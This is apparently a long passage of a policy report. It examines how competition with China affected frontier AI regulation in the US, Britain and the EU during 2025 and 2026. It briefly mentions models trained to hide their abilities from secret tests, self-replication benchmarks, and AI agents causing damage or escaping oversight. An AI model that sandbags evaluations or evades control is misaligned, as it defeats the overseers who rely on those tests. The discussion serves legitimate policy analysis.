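The administration argued that leading in AI is itself a protection. According to the Action Plan, dangers in the best American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have soon. A leading country's own testers can therefore find a dangerous ability in its laboratories before anyone hostile has it.

America's lead over China could give companies time to fix weaknesses that government testing finds. Suppose the government spent one month testing a new American model and then told power companies which of their systems the model could break into. British testers measured a lead of four to seven months in hacking, which would leave the companies three to six months to make repairs before anyone could download a comparable Chinese model.

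This argument seems right but incomplete, and it is the best reason to want an American lead. The benefit depends on somebody doing the testing and warning the power companies early enough for them to act. The argument supports compulsory tests, secure storage of model weights and limits on chip exports at least as well as it supports light regulation. In the 2013 race model, too, a lead makes the leader safer only because the leader gives up some of it to take precautions, so a government unwilling to give up any of its lead gets little safety from it.

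In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China lowers the standard of safety that officials accept, especially for military systems. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found quantitative risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate how likely a harm is, and society, through its representatives and regulators, should decide how much of it is tolerable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks people accept in ordinary life.

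Engineers can check a design against a number like that. Industrial safety systems, for example, have four grades. A system of the lowest grade may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one of the highest grade 0.001 to 0.01 percent.

Khlaaf and Myers West point out that no government has set limits of this kind for frontier AI, and that companies have substituted their own. In older industries, a "safety case" is an argument, with evidence, that a particular system meets a limit in a particular use. AI developers use the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining that or saying how probable it is. Officials then have a reason to accept the weaker claim, because waiting for a proper safety case looks like losing the race. Khlaaf and Myers West see this in the Pentagon, where a task force meant to work out how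 to evaluate generative AI ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. They expect this to weaken the military by leaving it with systems that an enemy can trick or break into. They also note that the "reliable power plants" Vance wanted to build depend for their reliability on the safety engineering he seemed to mock.

Their most persuasive argument is a historical comparison. The United States developed these methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not make careful standards impossible. But the Cold War record is worse than they suggest. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up largely because critics thought it favored promotion over regulation.

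The paper describes rhetoric and procedures, but it doesn't identify a system that the military deployed below its usual standard because of competition with China. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument supports the idea that rivalry weakens precaution, but they want more precaution against dangers other than loss of control. They consider most claims about existential risk speculative, and they think these claims and the arms race have both helped push ordinary safety engineering aside.

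### State laws and the argument from China

With no federal duty in place, states began to write their own. Supporters of the technology industry in Congress tried to stop them in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main defender in the Senate, argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

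That vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about catastrophic risk, because much of the opposition came from people worried about children, musicians whose voices AI can imitate, and the rights of states. But it shows that appealing to rivalry with China was not enough by itself to win the vote, even in a Congress where both parties wanted to beat China. An attempt to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill failed at the end of the year.

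Trump then acted without Congress, through an executive order of December 11, 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the order also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and raised the possibility of using federal funds as leverage against the states. An executive order can't cancel a state law, however. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law.

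In a national framework sent to Congress in March 2026, the White House (2026) asked for one light national standard for AI, "not fifty discordant ones". It argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, because of its importance to foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. The framework would restrict states much more than the Action Plan, which had promised not to interfere with their "prudent laws".

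The framework would remove state duties on frontier developers without replacing them with comparable federal ones, because Congress would not create a new federal body to make AI rules. The security agencies would learn to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. States would also lose the power to penalise a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. If a court read that broadly, it would weaken liability for misuse, which gives developers much of their reason to protect people who are not their customers. Congress has not passed the framework.

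Meanwhile three states passed laws aimed directly at frontier developers:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

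California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's audit requirement is the first in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement matters because California and New York mostly make companies describe their practices, while an auditor can check whether companies follow them.

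New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's December order, and Illinois acted four months after the national framework. Federal pressure did not stop either state, though it may have encouraged all three states to keep their laws modest and similar. None of the three laws gives the state a general power to block a dangerous model.

Competition with China is a weak argument against these laws. California's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so even if the paperwork cost $5 million a year, it would take at most 1 percent of revenue. The leading companies had also published safety frameworks before the law required them. The argument would fit fifty contradictory state laws, or a state rule that delayed every release for months, but so far both are hypothetical.

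The AI Now Institute reports that since the mid-2010s, industry and its allies have cited the race with China to oppose a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. Because they use the same argument against such different proposals, it probably reflects what companies want more than what China is doing.

The companies disagree about regulation. 高 reports that OpenAI wants federal rules to replace the states' and hopes that California, New York and Illinois will first adopt nearly identical laws, which Congress could then make national. Anthropic wants mandatory tests and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. It opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. Google proposes an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the government, to verify voluntary audits. All three compete with the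 same Chinese developers, so competition with China can't explain their differences.

### Selling chips to the rival

If an urgent race with China justified removing state safety laws, it should also have justified keeping the best American chips out of China. The Action Plan itself calls denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security", and it recommends using location features on the chips to detect smuggling. But about a week before the plan came out, the government had told Nvidia that it could resume selling one of its AI chips to China.

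| Date | Decision on chips for China |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government stops sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits |
| July and August 2025 | It allows them again, and Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from such sales |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the much faster H200, with 25 percent going to the government |
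| January 2026 | The Commerce Department issues a rule under which it decides on H200 sales case by case |

Under the January rule, a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China, Chinese buyers can receive at most half as many as American customers, and no buyer may use them for military purposes. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were still not among the chips approved for sale. The government collects the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from factories in Taiwan. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which had made the earlier 15 percent arrangement legally doubtful.

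Chinese companies can buy the chips only if their own government also allows it. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and at first held up the H200, because they want Chinese chipmakers to have the business. The January rule therefore created a managed trade that either government can stop.

The H200 has more than six times the processing speed of the H20, so this was a large concession. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia will keep writing software for its chips, and that money that would have helped Huawei catch up will go to an American company instead. Opponents reply that Chinese developers are short of computing power, as several of them admit, and that selling it to them reduces the American lead. Because both sides appeal to the race with China, the race doesn't determine which policy a government should choose.

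Nvidia's interests explain the loosening of chip export controls better than government revenue does, despite the attention revenue received. On $10 billion of sales the government would collect $2.5 billion, less than a twentieth of 1 percent of its annual spending. The AI Now Institute says the arms race stops helping the whole American industry when it comes to export controls, because they close a huge market to companies such as Nvidia and Oracle. Trade diplomacy also mattered. In July 2025 Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed.

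Concern about market share also shaped chip sales to friendlier countries. The Commerce Department approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It justified the exports by saying they would promote "continued American AI dominance".

The effect on catastrophic risk is hard to predict. If Chinese companies come closer to the American leaders, both sides take less care in most of the race models. But more chips might let Chinese developers run safety tests that the shortage now discourages. The government could have tried to secure that benefit by allowing sales only to companies that publish a safety framework and test their models before releasing the weights. The January conditions covered military use and smuggling but not how carefully a buyer develops AI.

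### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government can reward or punish precaution through its purchasing. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, decided that its AI contracts should permit any lawful use, and his officials asked Anthropic to drop both limits.

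The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use their equipment, and that a supplier should have no veto. It said it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared. Anthropic answered that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own. The second point is close to Khlaaf and Myers West's, though they would presumably want public standards, not a company's contract, to set the limit.

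On February 27, after Anthropic refused, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Officials had previously reserved that kind of label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The $200 million contract was worth less than 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $14 billion at the time, so losing it would not have hurt much. The label was a bigger threat because other companies that sell to the Pentagon might have had to stop using Claude.

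Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

The Pentagon wanted AI quickly because of rivalry with China, but it could have bought from other suppliers. Its attempt to exclude Anthropic from the market looks more like a political quarrel, and Lin's finding supports that interpretation. Anthropic had already annoyed the administration by opposing the ban on state AI laws.

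The disputed limits did not concern loss of control or AI-assisted attacks by criminals, but any developer that restricts what a powerful customer may do now has to consider retaliation as well as a lost sale. A court can take a month to help, even when it agrees with the developer.

### After Mythos: the order of June 2

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public brought Washington's attention back to what frontier models could do. By late May the White House had prepared an executive order and invited the heads of AI companies to the signing, which it then abruptly postponed (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a version on June 2. In a summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that AI systems could find unknown flaws in software, write working attacks and carry out complex operations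 with little human help, which are roughly the capabilities that had worried Anthropic about Mythos.

Under the order, security agencies design a secret test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access to such a model before the developer gives it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model before the public does so that they can strengthen their defences. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order says that nothing in it authorises a licence requirement or compulsory approval.

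Competition shaped the order's details. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days and that some people in the industry had pushed for 14. One of GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities, which would fit within 90 days but not 30. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still opens by attributing American leadership partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

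In practice the government was stricter than the order. In mid-June, according to 高, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Within the previous four months, another department had punished Anthropic for restricting how a customer could use its models. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to partners that officials approved one at a time. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain the basis for the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic and called for clear rules in law. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

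These decisions are the best evidence in the American case of what had held precaution back. The president was the same in June 2026 as in January 2025, and China was still the rival. Chinese models had, if anything, come closer to American ones. The difference was that officials could now see a model do something dangerous. This suggests that in 2025 many of them had sincerely regarded catastrophic risk as speculation, and that rivalry with China was more a reason to act on that belief than the source of it. Rivalry then helped determine how far they moved toward precaution.

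### The vetting plan of August

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unpublished but not classified. The next day officials went through it with more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not said when companies would begin using it. More than a month later, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that it was still not public.

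Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its skill, and an attacker could learn what the government considers possible. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules, because if people can't see the rules, the public can't tell whether a company has cooperated and customers can't reward one that has.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in research centres that the government already funds and that take no money from AI developers. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, since early access to the best model is a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one.

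The White House vetting plan exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan focuses on the strongest American products, and that the administration is trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that it loses the AI race to China. Open models were less capable, and a review of American ones would not cover DeepSeek or Z.ai. The Action Plan had also praised open American models for their "geostrategic value", and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had opposed early restrictions on them. But nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a check before release is most useful for open models.

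The procedure also misses models that a company never intends to release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July was one of these, so the 30 days would never have started. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that was dangerous only in biology could also go unreviewed.

CAISI might have covered some of these gaps, since it tests for biological and chemical dangers and has studied open-weight models. By the autumn it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and one of its partners, Scale AI, had published a test of chemical risks (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). But in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its own research.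 Its staff had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). They may therefore hesitate to report bad news about a company the White House favours, and outsiders have no way to notice while the center publishes nothing.

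## Britain and the European Union

The most capable AI models come from American companies, and the best open-weight ones from China. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the EU's best-known developer, Mistral of Paris, is much smaller than its American rivals. In 2024 and 2025 both Britain and the EU decided they had to catch up. They also kept some work on catastrophic risk. Britain has an expert institute without legal powers, while the EU has a law with large fines and a small staff to enforce it.

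### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three more summits followed, each under a different name.

| Summit | Official name | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU warned that frontier models could cause "catastrophic" harm |
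| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and several governments agreed to link their safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France announced €109 billion of investment in AI, and the EU a plan to raise €200 billion |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | India's IT minister counted more than $250 billion in investment pledges |

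In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron declared "a time for innovation and acceleration" (Fuelle and Lang, *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, 2025), and Vance gave his speech against "hand-wringing" at the same meeting. A new edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which began as a project of the Bletchley summit, still appeared two weeks before the New Delhi meeting, with the backing of more than 30 countries (Hill Dickinson, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). But governments now mostly discussed safety as a condition for getting people to use AI. After the New Delhi meeting, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told a committee of the UK Parliament that its central question had been how to treat adoption and innovation together with trust, security and safety.

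Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. British officials said the text did too little to address hard questions about national security. That reason is nearly the opposite of a further retreat from safety, which is what the refusal looks like.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on extreme risks, offers three possible explanations for the change of mood: changes of government, more urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. The change of government fits the United States well but Britain badly, because the Labour Party came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules that the Conservatives had declined to write. More urgent priorities fit Britain better, because its economy had grown slowly for years and the new ministers made growth their main goal.

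Competition clearly mattered too, though people tend to give DeepSeek too much of the credit. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* connects the rethinking in early 2025 with DeepSeek's sudden success, which may have strengthened a change already under way but can't have started it. DeepSeek released R1 a week after Britain published its growth plan and only three weeks before the Paris summit, whose French hosts had chosen its name and themes long before.

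### The British institute and its new name

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published on January 13, 2025. It made 50 recommendations, including zones where companies could build data centres more easily and a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030. Regulators were to report every year on how they had helped AI innovation.

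The plan also recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute, which the Conservative government had founded in 2023 to test frontier models. In a January 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker summarized the recommendation as strengthening the institute "in a way that does not impede growth".

On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services, so the government became a partner of a company whose models it tests.

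The government insisted that the institute's work would stay the same under the new name, but Tech Brew reported that Politico had found changes on the institute's website that matched themes in Vance's speech. Fuelle and Lang thought the name reflected a move away from existential risks and towards national security. That was a reasonable guess in mid-2025, but the institute's money, staff and publications since then don't support it.

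The institute began with £100 million, and in 2025 its recruitment material listed funding of £66 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the 2025 rate, without specifying how many years it would cover. The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than a hundred by October 2026, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

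The institute's publications are better evidence than its growth, because an organisation can grow while it moves to safer subjects. Two months after the change of name, it published RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. This is research on loss of control, the subject that the new name seemed to leave out. Later in 2025, the institute joined companies and other governments in launching a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its December 2025 report on trends found that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. In 2026, it published the tests of Chinese models' hacking abilities described earlier.

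The institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter dated November 29, 2026, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). It called this conclusion highly uncertain. The letter is strong evidence that the institute was still interested in catastrophic risk.

The institute's attention to severe risks grew after 2025, and the work it dropped was mostly on bias and other social harms. Its independence is harder to judge because it keeps some of its tests private. It can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

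### The postponed bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, mentioned the idea but listed no bill. Ministers hoped to publish one by Christmas.

In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed their AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and that they worried regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. By then ministers wanted a broader bill that would also settle a dispute between artists and technology companies over the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

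The first delay is fairly direct evidence that competition weakens precaution, although it comes from unnamed party sources. The second has a more ordinary explanation, because combining an unpopular copyright compromise with safety rules for a few companies was likely to slow both, whatever other countries were doing.

Ministers' answers in Parliament also leaned towards growth. In December 2025, the minister replying to a debate on AI safety turned first to new growth zones and access to computing power (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Asked about compulsory safety assessments in April 2026, Narayan said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

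This approach works for many products. A medical regulator can check an AI system that reads X-rays because it knows what the system is for and who will be hurt if it fails. But no such regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that helps someone make a weapon, and none would have been responsible for OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which caused damage during a test.

In the autumn of 2026, Narayan said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said that Britain lacked the data centres and that its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) called this an overstatement, since a company that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners but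 isn't forbidden to train. Even if Narayan were right about the law, it would not protect Britain from a model trained in California or Hangzhou.

Within days the government's tone changed. On October 12, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to address loss of control and the reporting of near misses. The bill strengthens the duties of hospitals, power companies and other essential services, extends them to data centres, and requires these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It mostly protects the targets of attacks and does little to make developers test their models. Burnham has acknowledged that it does not fully cover the problems AI creates.

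A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found that the government has no right to see a model before release, no compulsory incident reports, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no power to stop a dangerous release. It praised the institute but pointed out that, because cooperation is voluntary, the institute cannot insist on its assessment when a company's differs. The committee argued on economic grounds, citing estimates that AI could eventually make the economy up to £400 billion larger and saying that businesses and the public would not adopt AI they didn't trust.

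On November 30 Burnham told members of Parliament that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He proposed an international "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for it:

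- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham said that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. As of early December 2026, the government has not introduced a bill and has no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Khan (2026) objects in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "Principles are not laws."

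Waiting for other countries makes sense for precautions that would put British companies at a disadvantage, such as long delays before release, but not for incident reports or access for testers. These place little burden on developers, who already give the institute access voluntarily and must report serious incidents in California and the EU anyway. The summit is also nearly a year away, and Burnham himself said that the world could not wait until then to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

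Whittlestone had suggested that an incident might revive politicians' interest, and events in Britain fit this. Burnham spoke days after a cyberattack, probably carried out with the help of AI, forced services at the welfare ministry offline. He said Britain had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Britain was no less concerned about competitiveness than in 2025, but the danger had become visible, much as it had for American officials after Claude Mythos Preview.

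### What the EU asks of frontier developers

The EU, by contrast, began with a law. The AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach that number in about a month.

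The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models put on the market before that date. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models have to address.

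The EU's AI Act is so general that companies are unsure how much testing is enough. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they obey the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

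A developer that follows the safety chapter examines at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It decides in advance what level of each risk would be unacceptable. Before it releases a model, it writes a report for the EU's AI Office explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, usually with help from outside evaluators. After a serious incident, it must make a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It must also protect the model's weights from both insiders and outside hackers. Anthropic, which signed the code, had dropped some insiders from the threats covered by its own security standard two months earlier.

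OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three chapters of the code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and none of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories. Developers that did not sign must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts of the rules would badly hurt innovation. Its choice suggests that even a company hostile to regulation found the catastrophic-risk duties among the easier ones to accept.

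Common rules are easy to accept partly because each developer still sets its own limit on unacceptable risk. The rules stop a company from gaining an advantage by skipping tests altogether, but they do much less to stop companies from choosing lenient limits because their rivals have done so.

### The Draghi report and the digital omnibus

In September 2024, a month after the Act came into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, published a report on the EU's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He attributed much of the productivity gap between Europe and the United States to technology. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and about 70 percent of the most important AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. He estimated that the EU needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion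 of investment a year.

Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness named regulation as one of several causes of Europe's lag in technology. The EU had about 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators for digital networks. Compliance costs burden small companies most, so rules meant to restrain the largest companies may protect them from competition. Nearly 30 percent of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad.

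This is a good argument against duties that fall on thousands of small companies, but a much weaker one against duties that apply only to the few companies able to train a model with $10^{25}$ operations. Draghi seems to have recognized this distinction. In a speech in September 2025, he said that the codes of practice had clarified developers' responsibilities, and he called for a pause only in the next stage of the Act, which covers "high-risk" systems.

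The EU's AI Act applies the label "high-risk" to systems that make or influence important decisions about people, for instance in hiring, lending and policing, and to systems that control critical infrastructure or the safety of products. The label does not depend on how capable a model is.

In July 2025, the heads of 44 European companies, including Mistral, had called for a broader delay that also covered general-purpose models, but the Commission refused. In November it proposed the "digital omnibus", a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament adopted the AI part in June 2026, amid talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" (Raposo 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

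| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and some social scoring | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to inspect and fine developers of those models | August 2026 | No change |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | No change |
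| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market; no change for new ones |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | New | December 2, 2026 |

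The omnibus also simplifies the duties of smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo, who considers the Act excessive, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only gave Brussels more time.

The omnibus did not change the frontier duties, which is the most important fact about it for catastrophic risk. The delay also matters, because an AI system that manages a power grid or water supply can count as high-risk, and its failure could disable essential services. Operators of such systems now have sixteen more months before the rules on testing and human oversight apply to them.

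The Commission cited competitiveness as its reason for the delays, and its choice of which rules to delay supports this. The delayed high-risk rules affect banks, hospitals and manufacturers all over Europe. Frontier duties fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies, so the EU could keep them at little cost to its own industry. The EU's record is therefore weaker evidence against the claim about competition than it first seems. If Mistral or another European developer caught up with the leaders, the same duties would be harder to defend.

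The delay also had a practical reason. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet the high-risk rules were late, and without them many businesses would not have known how to comply. The Commission might have had to postpone those rules even if nobody had raised competition with the United States or China.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has been able to enforce the duties it could previously only explain. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the office can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order a company to correct a problem or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office can evaluate models even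 before their release.

For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $900 million. In the worked example at the start, the company lost $1.5 billion by accepting a delay that would have benefited everyone. A $900 million fine would not change its decision, even if the company were sure to be fined. An order to withdraw the model would probably matter more, because it would close a market of about 450 million people to the company until it complied.

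The threat depends on the office noticing a problem. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The British institute has about three times as many technical staff, though it can't issue fines. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. He wants the office to use its powers more actively.

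It has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations. The OpenAI employees who warned their executives about monitoring could have used such a channel. But the Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, and it is unclear how far it applies to a model that a developer uses only internally, like the one that caused most of the damage in July.

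National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as the contact point for the Act. The delay will weaken the high-risk rules when they take effect, but it matters less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly.

In February 2025 the Commission also dropped a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the *Financial Times* that the aim was to cut red tape and boost competition, and denied that she was yielding to Vance. Dropping the proposal may weaken protection against catastrophic risk more than the omnibus does, since bystanders depend on liability to make companies care about them. A separate EU law on defective products, which covers software from December 9, 2026, partly replaces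 the proposal. It lets individuals claim for injury and property damage, though a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

### Do lighter rules bring influence?

Fear of depending on foreign technology may give a smaller economy a reason to regulate AI lightly, apart from any wish to help its own companies. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee warned that the government's approach had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". It argued that Britain would fall behind competitors, lose international influence and come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology unless it did more to seize the opportunities (SCL summarises the report). Industry observers told Tech Monitor they were surprised, because they already considered Britain relatively hands-off.

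The argument is that a country with no AI industry has little to offer or withhold, and a developer that dislikes its rules can choose not to sell there. If the country were pleasant to work in, companies would open laboratories, train local experts and show officials their models early. Those officials would then understand the technology well enough for larger countries to listen to them.

British experience partly supports this. American developers let the institute test their models though no law requires it, and the institute has worked with its American counterpart on tests of Chinese models. Burnham could discuss the risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind over a weekend. But much of this influence probably comes from money and expertise. The government paid for a large technical team in 2023, and companies value the team's tests. The team would be just as skilled if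 it had a legal right to see models before release.

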